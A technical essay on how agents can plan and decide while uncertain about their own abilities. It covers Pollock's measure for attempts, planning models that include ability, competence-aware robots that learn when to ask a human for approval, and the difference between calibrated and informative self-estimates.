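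*The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003) replaced EV(try A) with EV(try A | can try A). With ordinary conditional probabilities this makes no difference, because anyone who tries is able to try. But by then Pollock was using causal probabilities, which keep earlier facts at the probabilities they had before the action, so that the action does not count as evidence about them. The added condition can then make a difference, because being able to try can be evidence about earlier facts.

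In the aeroplane example, suppose there is an even chance that earlier raids have crippled the enemy's air force. A crippled air force can't reach the plane, while an intact one destroys it half the time. The plane then has a 75% chance of surviving, and if it survives, the probability that the enemy is crippled rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose also that the attack would succeed with probability 0.9 against a crippled enemy and 0.3 against an intact one. Its chance of success is then 0.6 on the original odds, but 0.7 given that the plane has survived. The player should use 0.7, since the attack can only take place if the plane survives.

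### Why the measure works

Pollock admits that the formula looks as if he built it to fit the examples. He justifies it with a theorem about conditional policies. The policy "A if C" is to do A if the condition C holds and otherwise to perform none of the alternatives, where C comes before A. A driver deciding which road to take if there are roadworks on the usual one is choosing a policy of this kind. Its expected value is

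EV(A if C) = P(C) · EV(A | C) + P(not C) · EV(nothing | not C).

The expected value of doing nothing can be split in the same way:

EV(nothing) = P(C) · EV(nothing | C) + P(not C) · EV(nothing | not C).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms in which C is false and leaves

P(C) · [EV(A | C) − EV(nothing | C)].

Replacing A with "try A" and C with "can try A" turns this into Pollock's measure, so M(A) is the amount by which the policy "try A if you can try A" improves on doing nothing. Since the value of doing nothing is the same for every policy in the comparison, M(A) is greater than M(B) exactly when "try A if you can" has a higher expected value than "try B if you can". In the dollar example, one policy is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15 and the other is worth $11. Subtracting the guaranteed $10 gives 5 and 1 again.

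Pollock concludes that choosing an action amounts to adopting a policy of this kind. Such a policy also avoids the problem that ruled out attempts, because it requires nothing of the agent if the agent can't try A, and the agent can do what it requires otherwise. Pollock leaves open whether the axioms behind classical decision theory remain reasonable for these policies.

The "otherwise do nothing" part can undervalue a strategy, because an agent that finds it can't try one action may still have time for another. Suppose action D would bring you an extra $1.50 and you have a 50% chance of being able to try it. Its score is 0.75, below B's score of 1. But if you would find out that you can't try D in time to do B instead, aiming for D first is worth 0.5 × 1.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. Pollock mentions policies with such a second action but does not need them for his argument.

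### Whether the costs of deciding should count

Hedden treats decisions as options, so his proposal takes account of anything that results from deciding. Pollock thinks the consequences of deciding to do something are the wrong basis for judging whether to do it. If he decided to run for Congress, the decision might anger his wife and make him feel guilty. Yet running might do neither, because his wife might get excited about the campaign and he might see that it was the right thing to do.

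Pollock's other example is a trip to the grocery store. He decides to go this afternoon, but other tasks keep distracting him and he doesn't go, though he never changes his mind. The chance of this happening lowers the expected value of deciding to go, but Pollock thinks it doesn't affect whether he should go.

Hedden thinks such consequences should count. He uses his example of skipping church to argue that it is a mistake to recommend an action that looks good only if we assume the agent has not decided to do it. In a similar example from Schwarz, you are rewarded for closing your eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. Closing your eyes may have a high expected utility, since you would most likely do it unintentionally, but you cannot choose to close them unintentionally. A decision can also have benefits of its own. Schwarz notes that an anxious person may have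 good reason to make a decision just to stop worrying.

The Congress example is weaker than it first appears. The value of deciding to run includes everything the decision leads to, such as the campaign and his wife's change of heart. Suppose running is worth 10 more to him than not running, before counting the initial quarrel and guilt, which lower that value by 2. If he is sure to go through with it, deciding to run is worth 8, and he should still do it. The quarrel and guilt would change the answer only if they lowered the value by more than 10, and then he would be right to stay out of the race, since he can't have the campaign without them.

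Pollock's own formula does not clearly exclude the quarrel either. With ordinary conditional probabilities, supposing that the agent tries to run makes it almost certain that he decided to, so EV(try A) already includes the quarrel. With the causal probabilities of Pollock's later version, a quarrel that comes before the campaign is equally likely whether or not the agent goes on to run, so it does not affect the difference in expected value.

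Hedden and Pollock have a larger disagreement about the shopping example. Suppose going to the store is worth 10, ordering delivery is worth 7, and distractions keep the shopper at home half the times he decides to go. Deciding to go is then worth 5, so on Hedden's account he should order delivery. Pollock's measure gives 10 for going, because the shopper could have set out at any time, and P(can try A) does not cover the chance that he can try but never does. If he wants food in the house, Hedden's answer is more useful. Hedden can still criticize him for his weak self-control, but not for taking it into account.

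### Whether it is enough to compare attempts

Pollock reports that practical decision analysts handle the bus strike by redescribing "going to the film" as "trying to go to the film", which moves the uncertainty from the action into its consequences. The attempt is then worth 5 and the book 6, so the unchanged classical rule correctly favors the book.

Some decision theorists have told Pollock that the classical theory is purely mathematical and needs a separate theory to specify what its "actions" are. He does not object to this, but he points out that the founding texts use ordinary actions as examples. Savage describes a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl of five good ones, and Jeffrey describes a guest deciding which wine to take to a dinner party. Pollock's main objection is that if the rule covered only actions that an agent cannot fail to perform, it would not apply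 to any actions at all.

The two approaches hardly differ for a strategy that the agent can start at once. P(can try A) is close to 1, so M(A) is close to EV(try A) minus the value of doing nothing, and M ranks strategies in the same order as the selection rule. For the earlier contract, where the agent gains or loses 1, both approaches give 2p − 1.

A delay makes the additional probability more important. Suppose the work starts next week, and let q be the agent's credence that it will have the software it needs by then. If the agent owes nothing when it can't start, the contract is worth q(2p − 1). When q is positive, whether accepting is better than declining depends only on p, because q doesn't change the sign of 2p − 1. But q can affect the choice between two contracts. A contract with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 is worth 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 that a contract with q = 1 and p = 0.75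 is worth.

Now suppose the agent must also pay 1 if it accepts the contract and is then unable to start. Accepting is worth q(2p − 1) − (1 − q), which is −0.1 for q = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Pollock's measure still gives 0.4 if we apply it to doing the task, because it gives being unable to try the same value as doing nothing. If we instead apply it to accepting the contract, which the agent can do today, being unable to start becomes one of the outcomes, and the measure correctly gives −0.1.

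The analysts' method therefore works as long as the redescribed option allows for the case in which the agent makes no attempt. "Setting out for the bus stop" allows for this case, but "trying to attack with the aeroplane" does not. Pollock's theorem supports this conclusion, and he accepts that the classical rule gives the right answers when applied to conditional policies. He could object that even setting out for the bus stop lies slightly in the future and might be impossible, but over a few seconds that risk is tiny and much the same for every option, so it rarely changes the ranking.

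Adam Morton, reviewing Pollock's *Thinking about Acting* (2006), calls Pollock's treatment of the problem suggestive and imaginative but warns that "try" is a very ambiguous word. He reports Pollock's argument that at least some of the ambiguities don't affect the comparison between actions. In Holguín and Lederman's example of the ambiguity, someone trains to climb Everest and buys plane tickets to Nepal, but a pandemic forces her to cancel the trip. She has tried to climb Everest in one sense but not in another.

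Both senses of "try" give the same result in the dollar example. In the strict sense, you have a 50% chance of being able to try A, so A scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5. If preparations count as trying, you can certainly try A and have a 50% chance of succeeding. The attempt is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, and subtracting the guaranteed $10 leaves 5.

The results differ if the preparations cost money. Suppose you must spend $3 before you find out whether you can go further. In the broad sense of trying, A scores 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 7 − 10 = 2. In the strict sense, it scores 0.5 × (17 − 10) = 3.5, because this leaves out the $3 you lose when you get no further. The broad sense gives the right answer here, so an attempt should include every step that costs money.

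Morton also worries that an agent that builds its limitations into its decisions has more to work out than the ideal agent of the classical theory, and that the extra work may overwhelm it. As he puts it, "being knowingly finite seems harder yet." He acknowledges that Pollock argues at each stage that the calculations are manageable. But people also make slips, and a procedure that saves time and memory may be harder to follow accurately. So even a procedure that would work well if people followed it may not be one they should try to follow.

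### Two probabilities about oneself

For a strategy that either succeeds or fails, let q be the agent's credence that it will be able to try and p its credence that it would succeed if it tried. With U_0 as the value of doing nothing when it is able to try, Pollock's measure becomes

M = q · [p · U_success + (1 − p) · U_fail − U_0].

The two credences depend on different evidence. To estimate q, the agent must predict whether it will have a plan, the materials and the necessary information when the time comes. To estimate p, it must judge its skill and the difficulty of the task, supposing that it has started. In the war game, this supposition raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7.

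When the only alternative is to do nothing, overestimating q exaggerates a strategy's expected gain or loss but does not change its sign. Overestimating p can make a negative expected utility look positive. When the agent is comparing several strategies, either mistake can lead it to choose the wrong one.

A single overall chance of success is usually not enough to calculate M. For example, an agent might estimate that it has a 45% chance of completing next week's contract. It gains 1 if it completes the contract, loses 1 if it starts but fails, and owes nothing if it can't start. If its chance of being able to start, q, is 0.5 and its chance of then succeeding, p, is 0.9, the contract is worth 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, the overall chance is still 45%, but the contract is worth nothing because an agent that starts is as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1.

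## Putting abilities into the planning model

A strategy with many steps can fail at any one of them, and several steps may depend on the same skill. Each step gives the agent some evidence about that skill, so the agent can change course along the way. To estimate the value of such a strategy, the agent needs a model of how the situation changes from one action to the next, and that model must include the agent's own abilities.

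### States, actions, transitions and policies

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives the immediate reward for taking an action in a state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Most versions give later rewards less weight.

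*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. The state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang, and the actions are to go straight, turn, go back or stay put. The truck's reward is −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 for each step the gang holds it, and +1,000 for arriving uncaught. If ground sensors always reveal where the gang is, the truck can plan with an ordinary Markov decision process. Otherwise the gang's position is hidden, and the truck needs a partially observable Markov decision process, which plans with a probability distribution over that position.

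Ability can be a hidden variable in the same way. Let w be the state of the world, a an action and c the agent's level of ability. The transition function becomes P(w′ | w, a, c), so a skilled agent and an unskilled one can take the same action in the same state and face different odds. The agent can't observe c directly, so it keeps a joint belief b(w,c). If its ability stays fixed, it updates this belief after each action and observation o by Bayes' rule:

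b′(w′,c) ∝ P(o | w′,c) · Σ_w P(w′ | w, a, c) · b(w,c).

A strategy is now a policy π that specifies an action for every belief the agent might come to hold. Its value at the start is

V(π) = Σ_{w,c} b(w,c) · V_π(w,c),

where V_π(w,c) is the expected total reward of following π when w is the true state and c the true ability. This is the selection rule again, with a policy as the strategy. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, trace work on decision processes with imprecise transition functions back to 1973. Those models use a distribution over possible transition functions, and here each value of c picks out one such function.

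### Why beliefs about the world and the self must be joint

Suppose a strategy always uses up 3 units of utility and yields 10 only if the world is favourable and the agent is able. The agent gives each condition a probability of 1/2. The strategy's expected utility is 10 · P(favourable and able) − 3, so, as with the programming contract, it depends on how the two conditions are correlated.

| Relation between the conditions | P(favourable and able) | Value |
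|---|---|---|
| never hold together | 0 | −3 |
| independent | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| always hold together | 0.5 | 2 |

The strategy breaks even when the probability that both conditions hold is 0.3. If each condition has probability 1/2, this joint probability is (1 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation between the conditions. The attempt is therefore worthwhile when ρ exceeds 0.2.

Even if the agent's beliefs are independent at first, a failed attempt makes them dependent. Suppose both conditions are fixed, and the agent tries and fails. It can now rule out the case in which both hold, which leaves three cases with a probability of 1/3 each. Its credence in each condition falls to 1/3, and its credence in both together falls to 0. An agent that stored only the separate probabilities would multiply them and get 1/9. If a second attempt reduced utility by 1 instead of 3, this agent would value it at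 10/9 − 1 ≈ 0.11 and try again, even though it had no chance of success.

In robotics, the correlation often has a physical cause. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, worked with a wheeled robot that judges distances with a pair of cameras. Reflective surfaces and obstacles without visible texture cause errors in its depth estimates, so its ability to get down a corridor depends on what is in the corridor. Their planner divides the map into short stretches and keeps a belief about failure for each one. A neural network trained on earlier failures turns a camera image into a probability of failure, p, and the planner adds this to its belief in the form of log odds:

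l_t = log(p / (1 − p)) + l_{t−1} − l_0.

Here l_t is the log odds of failure after the robot has travelled the stretch t times, and l_0 is the starting value. Suppose the starting probability of failure is 5% and the estimate from the images is 60%. The robot's belief is 60% after one pass and about 98% after a second pass with the same reading. The formula treats the two passes as independent evidence, so the robot will be too sure if it has photographed the same shiny wall twice.

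Rabiee and colleagues compared this planner with one that only counts past failures on each stretch. In a maze, a real robot completed all 11 of its tasks with the new planner and 73% with the counting planner. On the floor of a large building the figures were 100% and 80% of 20 tasks, and in simulation they were 97% and 83% of 100 tasks. The real-robot trials are small, but the new planner did better in all three tests. It did so because it has learned which kinds of surface cause trouble and can recognise them anywhere, whereas the counting planner has to fail in a place before it can learn to avoid it, and its counts are no use in a new building.

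### A ten-step plan

Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent's average chance of success at each step is 0.9. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

Now suppose the agent is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.99 chance at every step, or weak, with a 0.81 chance at every step. The average for a single step is still 0.9, but the plan's chance of success is

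½ · 0.99^10 + ½ · 0.81^10 = ½ · 0.904 + ½ · 0.122 = 0.51.

The plan is more likely to succeed than the independent calculation implies, because each success is evidence that the agent is strong. The first step has a 0.9 chance of success, but if the first nine steps succeed, the tenth has a 0.96 chance. For a contract that pays 1 for completing the plan and costs 1 for failing, the independent calculation gives an expected value of −0.30, so the agent should decline. The calculation with shared ability gives 0.03, so the agent should accept.

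Shared ability has the opposite effect when the agent needs only one success. With two independent tries at a task, each with a 0.9 chance of success, both fail 1% of the time. If the agent is instead either strong or weak throughout, both fail 1.8% of the time, because a weak agent is weak on both tries. An agent that ignores this will trust its backup plans too much.

The independent calculation is convenient, and some robot planners use it. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) define the competence of a skill as its expected rate of success in the situations where the robot uses it. A skill that grasps a ball from the floor 80% of the time has a competence of 0.8. They calculate a plan's chance of success by multiplying the competences of its skills. To find the most reliable plan, they give each skill a weight of −log(c), where c is its competence, and use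 an ordinary planner to find the sequence with the lowest total weight. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total is the one most likely to succeed. For example, three skills at 0.9 have a total weight of 0.32, and two skills at 0.8 have a total of 0.45. The planner therefore chooses the longer plan, which succeeds 73% of the time instead of 64%.

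This method requires a skill's success rate to be the same in every state where the robot can start it. Kumar and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that it can fail, for example when the way a robot grasps an object affects whether it can then put the object down. Their robot makes a new plan whenever a skill fails, which reduces the effect of such errors. But the assumption can still lead a planner to choose the wrong plan. If the alternative to the ten-step plan is a single action with a 0.45 chance of success, a planner that multiplies averages gives the ten-step plan a 0.35 chance and picks the single action, even though with shared ability the ten-step plan would succeed 51% of the time.

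### Competence-aware systems

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner for a machine that can ask a person for help. The machine has to decide what to do and how much of it to do alone, so the planner pairs every action with a level of autonomy, and every state with the level the machine has just used. The main version has four levels.

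| Level | The person's part | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | does the action for the machine | depends on the person |
| 1: verified | approves or refuses in advance | the machine acts if the person approves, and stays where it is otherwise |
| 2: supervised | watches and can take over | the machine acts unless the person overrides it |
| 3: unsupervised | none | the machine acts |

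The planner combines three models. The domain model gives the transitions and costs of ordinary actions. The autonomy model lists the levels that the machine may use for each action in each state, together with their costs. The human feedback model gives the probability that the person will approve, refuse, override or stay silent, and the cost of the person's time. If λ is the probability of approval at the verified level, and T(w′ | w, a) is the ordinary transition function, the probability of ending up in state w′ is

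λ · T(w′ | w, a) + (1 − λ) · [w′ = w],

where the bracket equals 1 if the state has not changed and 0 otherwise. The planner then looks for the permitted policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal.

A delivery robot at a closed door shows how the planner picks a level. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 6 to having a person open the door, 1 to asking for approval and 2 to having a person watch. The robot may not yet act unsupervised. It opens the door if the person allows it, and if the person refuses or overrides, the person opens the door, which adds the penalty of 6. If the person objects half the time, the expected penalty is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 for asking, 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 for supervision and 6 for leaving the door to the person, so the robot should ask. If the person approved only 10% of the time, the expected penalty for asking would be 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and it would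 be better to hand over the door at once.

The approval and override rates are unknown at first, so the machine records each response and re-estimates them as it works. It also sometimes tries a neighbouring level of autonomy, and is more likely to do so if that level seems to have high expected utility. If the new level is not yet permitted, the machine must first get the person's permission, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

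They define the machine's competence, for an action in a given state, as the level that would have the lowest cost if the machine knew exactly how the person responds. A system that always works at this level is level-optimal. They prove that the system becomes level-optimal in the long run if both it and the person meet certain conditions. The system must keep encountering every combination of state and action, and its estimates of the person's responses must converge. The person must be willing to allow every level on some path from the starting level to the best one, and must respond consistently, apart from occasional errors, and in a way that does not change over time.

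Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulation, averaging each result over ten trials. A campus delivery robot had to get through doors and over crosswalks. At first, it could only ask for approval or hand over control at these obstacles. As it repeated the same delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows.

| Share of actions | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
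|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot was choosing the best level in almost all the states it could still reach on its route. Across the whole campus, it did so in only about 90% of states, because it had rarely or never visited some places. When the start and destination varied, it reached nearly 100% campus-wide, but this took 450 episodes and about 375 responses. In a third experiment, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by crossing into the oncoming lane. It reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 responses, and learned to complete the manoeuvre unsupervised.

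Competence in this sense belongs to the machine and the person together, unlike the hidden variable c, and Basich and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges the machine can lower it. Suppose the robot could open every door but the person wrongly believed that it could open only half of them. The robot would learn to expect a refusal half the time, and would plan exactly like a robot that really could open only half of them. But the machine can learn from a refusal without breaking anything, so the method works best where failures are serious and the person is a good judge of what the machine can do.

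### Reporting confidence and improving skills

Israelsen and colleagues leave the decision to a person and have the machine report how well it is likely to do. Their framework, factorised machine self-confidence, splits this judgment into five factors: whether the machine has correctly interpreted the user's goals, whether its model fits the world, whether its planning method is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how well it has done on similar tasks. A dispatcher could use these scores to decide whether to send the truck.

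The score for outcomes shows how this differs from expected utility. The machine simulates many runs of its policy and compares each result with a standard that the user has set. Let G be the average amount by which results exceed the standard, counting results below it as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, calculated in the same way. In its simplest form, the score is

(G − L) / (G + L),

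which runs from −1 to 1. For the contract that gains or loses 1, with a standard of zero, G is p and L is 1 − p, so the score is 2p − 1, the same as the expected utility. But consider the strategy that costs 3 and pays 10, when the two conditions always hold together. It gains 7 half the time and loses 3 half the time, so G is 3.5, L is 1.5 and the score is 0.4. The contract at p = 0.7 also scores 0.4, though its expected utility is 0.4 and that of the strategy is 2. The score shows how gains compare with losses, which is useful to a supervisor, but it should not replace expected utility in choosing between strategies.

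The simulated runs also use the machine's own model. If the model leaves out something important, the outcome score will be wrong, and the user has to rely on the factor that checks the model. Israelsen and colleagues developed methods for only two of the five factors, outcomes and planning quality, and they regard the other three as harder to compute.

Kumar and colleagues use success estimates to decide what a robot should practise in its free time. The robot predicts how much each skill would improve with practice and how much that would raise its success on the tasks people give it. It doesn't simply practise its worst skill, because it may be unable to improve that skill or may never need it. Suppose a plan needs two skills with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.9, so the plan's chance of success is 0.45. If practice would raise the first skill to 0.52 or the second to 0.98, the plan's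 chance would rise to 0.47 or 0.49 respectively, so the robot should practise the second skill even though it is already better at it. In three simulated environments, this method needed less practice than seven alternatives. A real robot with an arm also got better at two long tasks after a few hours of practising by itself.

More recent work uses success estimates at other points in planning. The planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) discards paths through regions where the vehicle's perception model is unreliable, and if no safe path is left, the vehicle backs up and turns away. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) coordinates robot skills by estimating and maximising the chance that a whole sequence succeeds, and extends this to tasks described in ordinary language. In *Autonomous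 Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026), a robot that assembles bricks logs its failures, and the failure rates change the costs that its planner uses. The planner could then add a camera check before a risky step or choose a less worn brick, though the researchers still made these changes by hand. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) more directly asks a language model for the plan's probability of success and tells it not to anchor on 0.8.

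### Where the models break

All these methods estimate ability from past experience, so they are least reliable on new tasks. Kumar and colleagues define competence relative to the situations in which the robot has been using a skill, and new tasks can change those situations. Rabiee and colleagues trained a network that recognised more than 70% of failures in a new environment. Most of its errors came from hazards that looked very different from those in its training data.

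Abilities can also change through wear, damage or practice. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts when a worn part lowers its true chance of success to 0.6. Its contracts pay 1 for success and cost it 3 for failure, so it breaks even at a success probability of 0.75. If it keeps using its overall success rate as its estimate, it will need about 100 more attempts before the estimate falls to 0.75, and it will lose an average of 0.6 on each. Giving old results less weight would lower the estimate sooner but leave the agent with less data. Kumar and colleagues face the same problem, because their robot's skills change each time it learns from practice and it may use a skill only a few times in between. They use a statistical model of how competence changes over time. The convergence proof for competence-aware systems assumes that the machine's abilities stay fixed, and Basich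 and colleagues left relearning faster after a change for future work.

A model may also lack a state for the cause of a failure. The doughnut truck's designers may not have considered how unusual weather affects its ground sensors or how heat affects its processor. Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of a cause the model doesn't contain. Israelsen and colleagues add that a complex machine depends on too many assumptions for anyone to list and check them all.

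Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and whose model doesn't distinguish between them. The person always approves push doors and always refuses pull doors, but the answers look random to the robot. If half the doors are of each kind, the robot from the earlier example will keep asking at every door, at an average cost of 4. If it could tell the doors apart, it could eventually open push doors unsupervised at no cost and leave pull doors to the person at a cost of 6, for an average of 3. More experience with the original model would not produce this saving, because the robot's estimate of a 50% approval rate is already accurate.

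*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* offers a partial remedy. When the person's responses in some state remain hard to predict after at least 30 encounters, the system searches its unused sensor data for a feature that would explain them. It adds the feature if this improves its predictions enough on data it has set aside. Basich and colleagues tested this on a simulated campus where the robot at first tracked only crosswalk traffic and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility, door size and whether a door had to be pushed or pulled. With varied deliveries, the improved system chose the best level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states. When the delivery was always the same, the original system stayed below 40% in the states it had visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the improved one, despite receiving over 100 more responses.

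The search can find a feature only if the robot's sensors already measure it and its value varies in the robot's experience. On the fixed delivery, the robot used a single crosswalk, where the visibility was always the same, so it never discovered that visibility mattered.

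## What calibrated self-estimates guarantee, and what they do not

The robot that couldn't tell push doors from pull doors had an accurate estimate of how often the person would approve, but the estimate was the same at every door, so it didn't help the robot choose between them. An agent's estimates of its own success can likewise match how often it succeeds without separating the tasks it can do from those it can't.

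### What calibration means

Let r be the agent's estimate of its chance of success at a task, and let Y be 1 if it would succeed and 0 if it would fail. The estimates are calibrated if, for every value v that the agent uses,

E[Y | r = v] = v.

A calibrated agent would succeed, for example, at 60% of the tasks to which it gives a 0.6 chance of success. Apart from the notation, this is the definition that Gopalan and Hu (2025) use for forecasts in general in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Calibration describes groups of tasks, and different forecasters can form different groups. In Gopalan and Hu's example, one calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another puts it at 30%. This is possible because it may rain on 60% of the days the first forecaster groups with tomorrow and on 30% of the days the second groups with it.

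Suppose the utilities of success, failure and declining are the same for every task, so that the break-even probability p* is also the same. A calibrated agent that looks only at r should then attempt a task when r is above p* and decline when r is below it.

1. A rule that uses r alone must treat all tasks with the same estimate alike. (It could also choose at random, but that only mixes the results of attempting and declining.)
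2. Among the tasks with r = v, calibration means that a share v would succeed. Attempting them instead of declining therefore changes the average utility by (v − p*)(U_success − U_fail), which is positive when v is above p* and negative when v is below it.
3. The rule can treat each value of r separately, so the rule that is best for every value is best overall.

Gopalan and Hu prove this for any set of actions and any payoffs. They also prove the converse, that the estimates are calibrated if trusting them is the best policy in every decision problem. Suppose the agent must name a number a and receives 1 − (a − Y)². If it trusts its estimates, it names r. Its best answer is the actual success rate among tasks with that estimate, so naming r lowers its average payoff by the squared difference between r and that rate. This loss is zero for every r only if the estimates are calibrated.

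Calibration also lets the agent predict its earnings. If it accepts ten contracts at an estimate of 0.8, gaining 1 for each success and losing 1 for each failure, it expects to earn 6, and it will average 6 over many such batches. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no surprises" and the guarantee about the best rule "no regrets".

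### Discrimination

Neither guarantee requires the estimates to be informative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives two examples of calibrated predictors. One reports the true probability given the evidence, and the other ignores the evidence and always reports the overall average.

Suppose an agent receives 100 contracts on the same terms and could complete 50 of them. The table shows what it earns with different estimates. The last column gives the average of (r − Y)², a common score for probability forecasts, where lower is better.

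| Estimates | Calibrated | Contracts accepted | Earnings | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every task | yes | any number | 0 on average | 0.25 |
| 0.9 for one half, 0.1 for the other | yes | 50 | 45 − 5 = 40 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 for solvable tasks, 0.6 for unsolvable ones | no | 100 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 0.18 |
| The same, corrected to 1 and 0 | yes | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The agent that always says 0.5 is calibrated and earns nothing. The agent that says 0.95 for tasks it can do and 0.6 for tasks it can't is overconfident about every task in the second group, and it also earns nothing. But it ranks the tasks perfectly, so raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which has the same effect as correcting its estimates, would bring its earnings to 50. No correction could help the agent that always says 0.5, because its estimates don't distinguish the tasks it can do from the ones it can't.

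The squared error separates these two faults. If p is the actual success rate among tasks with the estimate r, then

E[(r − Y)²] = E[(r − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, which statisticians call refinement, gets smaller as the estimates better separate successes from failures. The agent that always says 0.5 scores 0 on the first term and 0.25 on the second, and the agent that says 0.95 or 0.6 scores 0.18 and 0. An agent that can look up its past results can remove its miscalibration but not the error measured by the second term.

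*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) examines whether a perfectly calibrated predictor is always better to use than a miscalibrated one. It is not, even when nobody corrects the miscalibrated estimates. An agent that assigned a 0.8 chance of success to every task it could solve and 0.3 to every task it couldn't would be miscalibrated, but it would accept exactly the right contracts and earn 50.

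### The cost of overconfidence

Now suppose that the agent's estimate r is above p* but its actual success rate p on such tasks is below p*. It attempts tasks that it should decline. As before, attempting is worth (p − p*)(U_success − U_fail) more than declining, and this amount is now negative. The average loss per task is therefore

(p* − p)(U_success − U_fail).

The estimate r does not appear in this formula, so an agent that accepts the contract with a true chance of 0.4 loses the same 0.2 on average whether it believes its chance is 0.55 or 0.99. More extreme overconfidence does harm by raising the estimates for more tasks above the threshold. An underconfident agent declines tasks it should attempt when r is below p* and p is above it, and gives up an average of (p − p*)(U_success − U_fail) on each one.

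Because p* lies between p and r, the loss on a task is at most the error |r − p| times the difference between the utilities of success and failure. The average of |r − p| is the *expected calibration error*, the most common measure of miscalibration. If it is 0.05, and success is worth 1 and failure −1, an agent that trusts its estimates loses at most 0.1 per contract on average.

The actual loss may be much smaller. Consider two agents that overestimate every chance by 0.1. The first estimates every chance at 0.55 when it is really 0.45, so it loses 0.1 on every contract. The second has estimates spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. It makes a wrong decision only when its estimate is between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens about 11% of the time, so its average loss is about 0.011. Gopalan and Hu use an example like the second agent to show that the loss can be as small as the square of the calibration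 error. Overconfidence therefore leads to the largest losses when many of the tasks are close to break-even.

### Long shots

Small errors in an agent's estimate of its chance of success can matter a lot when the payoff is very large. Suppose an attempt requires a stake of 1, success returns 1,000, and declining is worth 0. The break-even probability is then 1 in 1,000. An agent that estimates its chance at 1 in 500 values the attempt at 0.002 × 1,000 − 1 = 1. If its chance is really 1 in 5,000, the attempt is worth 0.0002 × 1,000 − 1 = −0.8. This error of less than 0.002 would hardly affect the agent's expected calibration error, but it leads the agent to make an attempt that loses 80% of the stake on average.

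Discovering the mistake would also take a very long time. To estimate a success rate p with a standard error of one tenth of p, an agent needs about 100(1 − p)/p trials. That is 100 trials for a rate of 1/2 and about 100,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Failures are weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of 1 in 500 would fail 100 times in a row 82% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 would do so 98% of the time. The higher estimate would look implausible only after about 1,500 failures in a row, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if that estimate were right.

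If the payoff is ten times larger, the break-even probability is about ten times lower and the agent needs about ten times as many trials. For the largest payoffs, the estimate must therefore come almost entirely from the agent's prior beliefs about itself. An agent can sometimes reduce the number of trials it needs by dividing the task into stages. Suppose success requires three stages, each with a 0.1 chance once the previous one has succeeded. About 900 trials of each stage would estimate each rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, and the product of the three rates would have a standard error of about 17% of its value. But the agent has to test the later stages under the conditions it would face after succeeding at the earlier ones.

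### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that a rational agent will expect to be calibrated, though not that it will be. He imagined a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day and learns the next day whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all his forecasts come from a single probability distribution that he updates on whatever he learns. A tester may select days by any rule that uses only the information available when the forecaster makes his forecast. Dawid showed that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster is certain that the difference between his average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

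The proof looks at the forecast errors. Whatever has happened so far, the forecaster expects the next error, Y − r, to be zero on average. Multiply the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 1/2, on the third by 1/3, and so on, and keep a running total. Its variance can never exceed

¼ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24.

A weighted running total of this kind converges to a finite limit with probability 1. By a standard result, the ordinary average of the errors then goes to zero.

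The theorem also covers an agent that attempts one task after another and sees each result. The agent decides whether to attempt a task before it knows the outcome, so "tasks I attempted at an estimate of about 0.7" is a permissible test set. The agent is certain that in the long run it will succeed at about 70% of these tasks.

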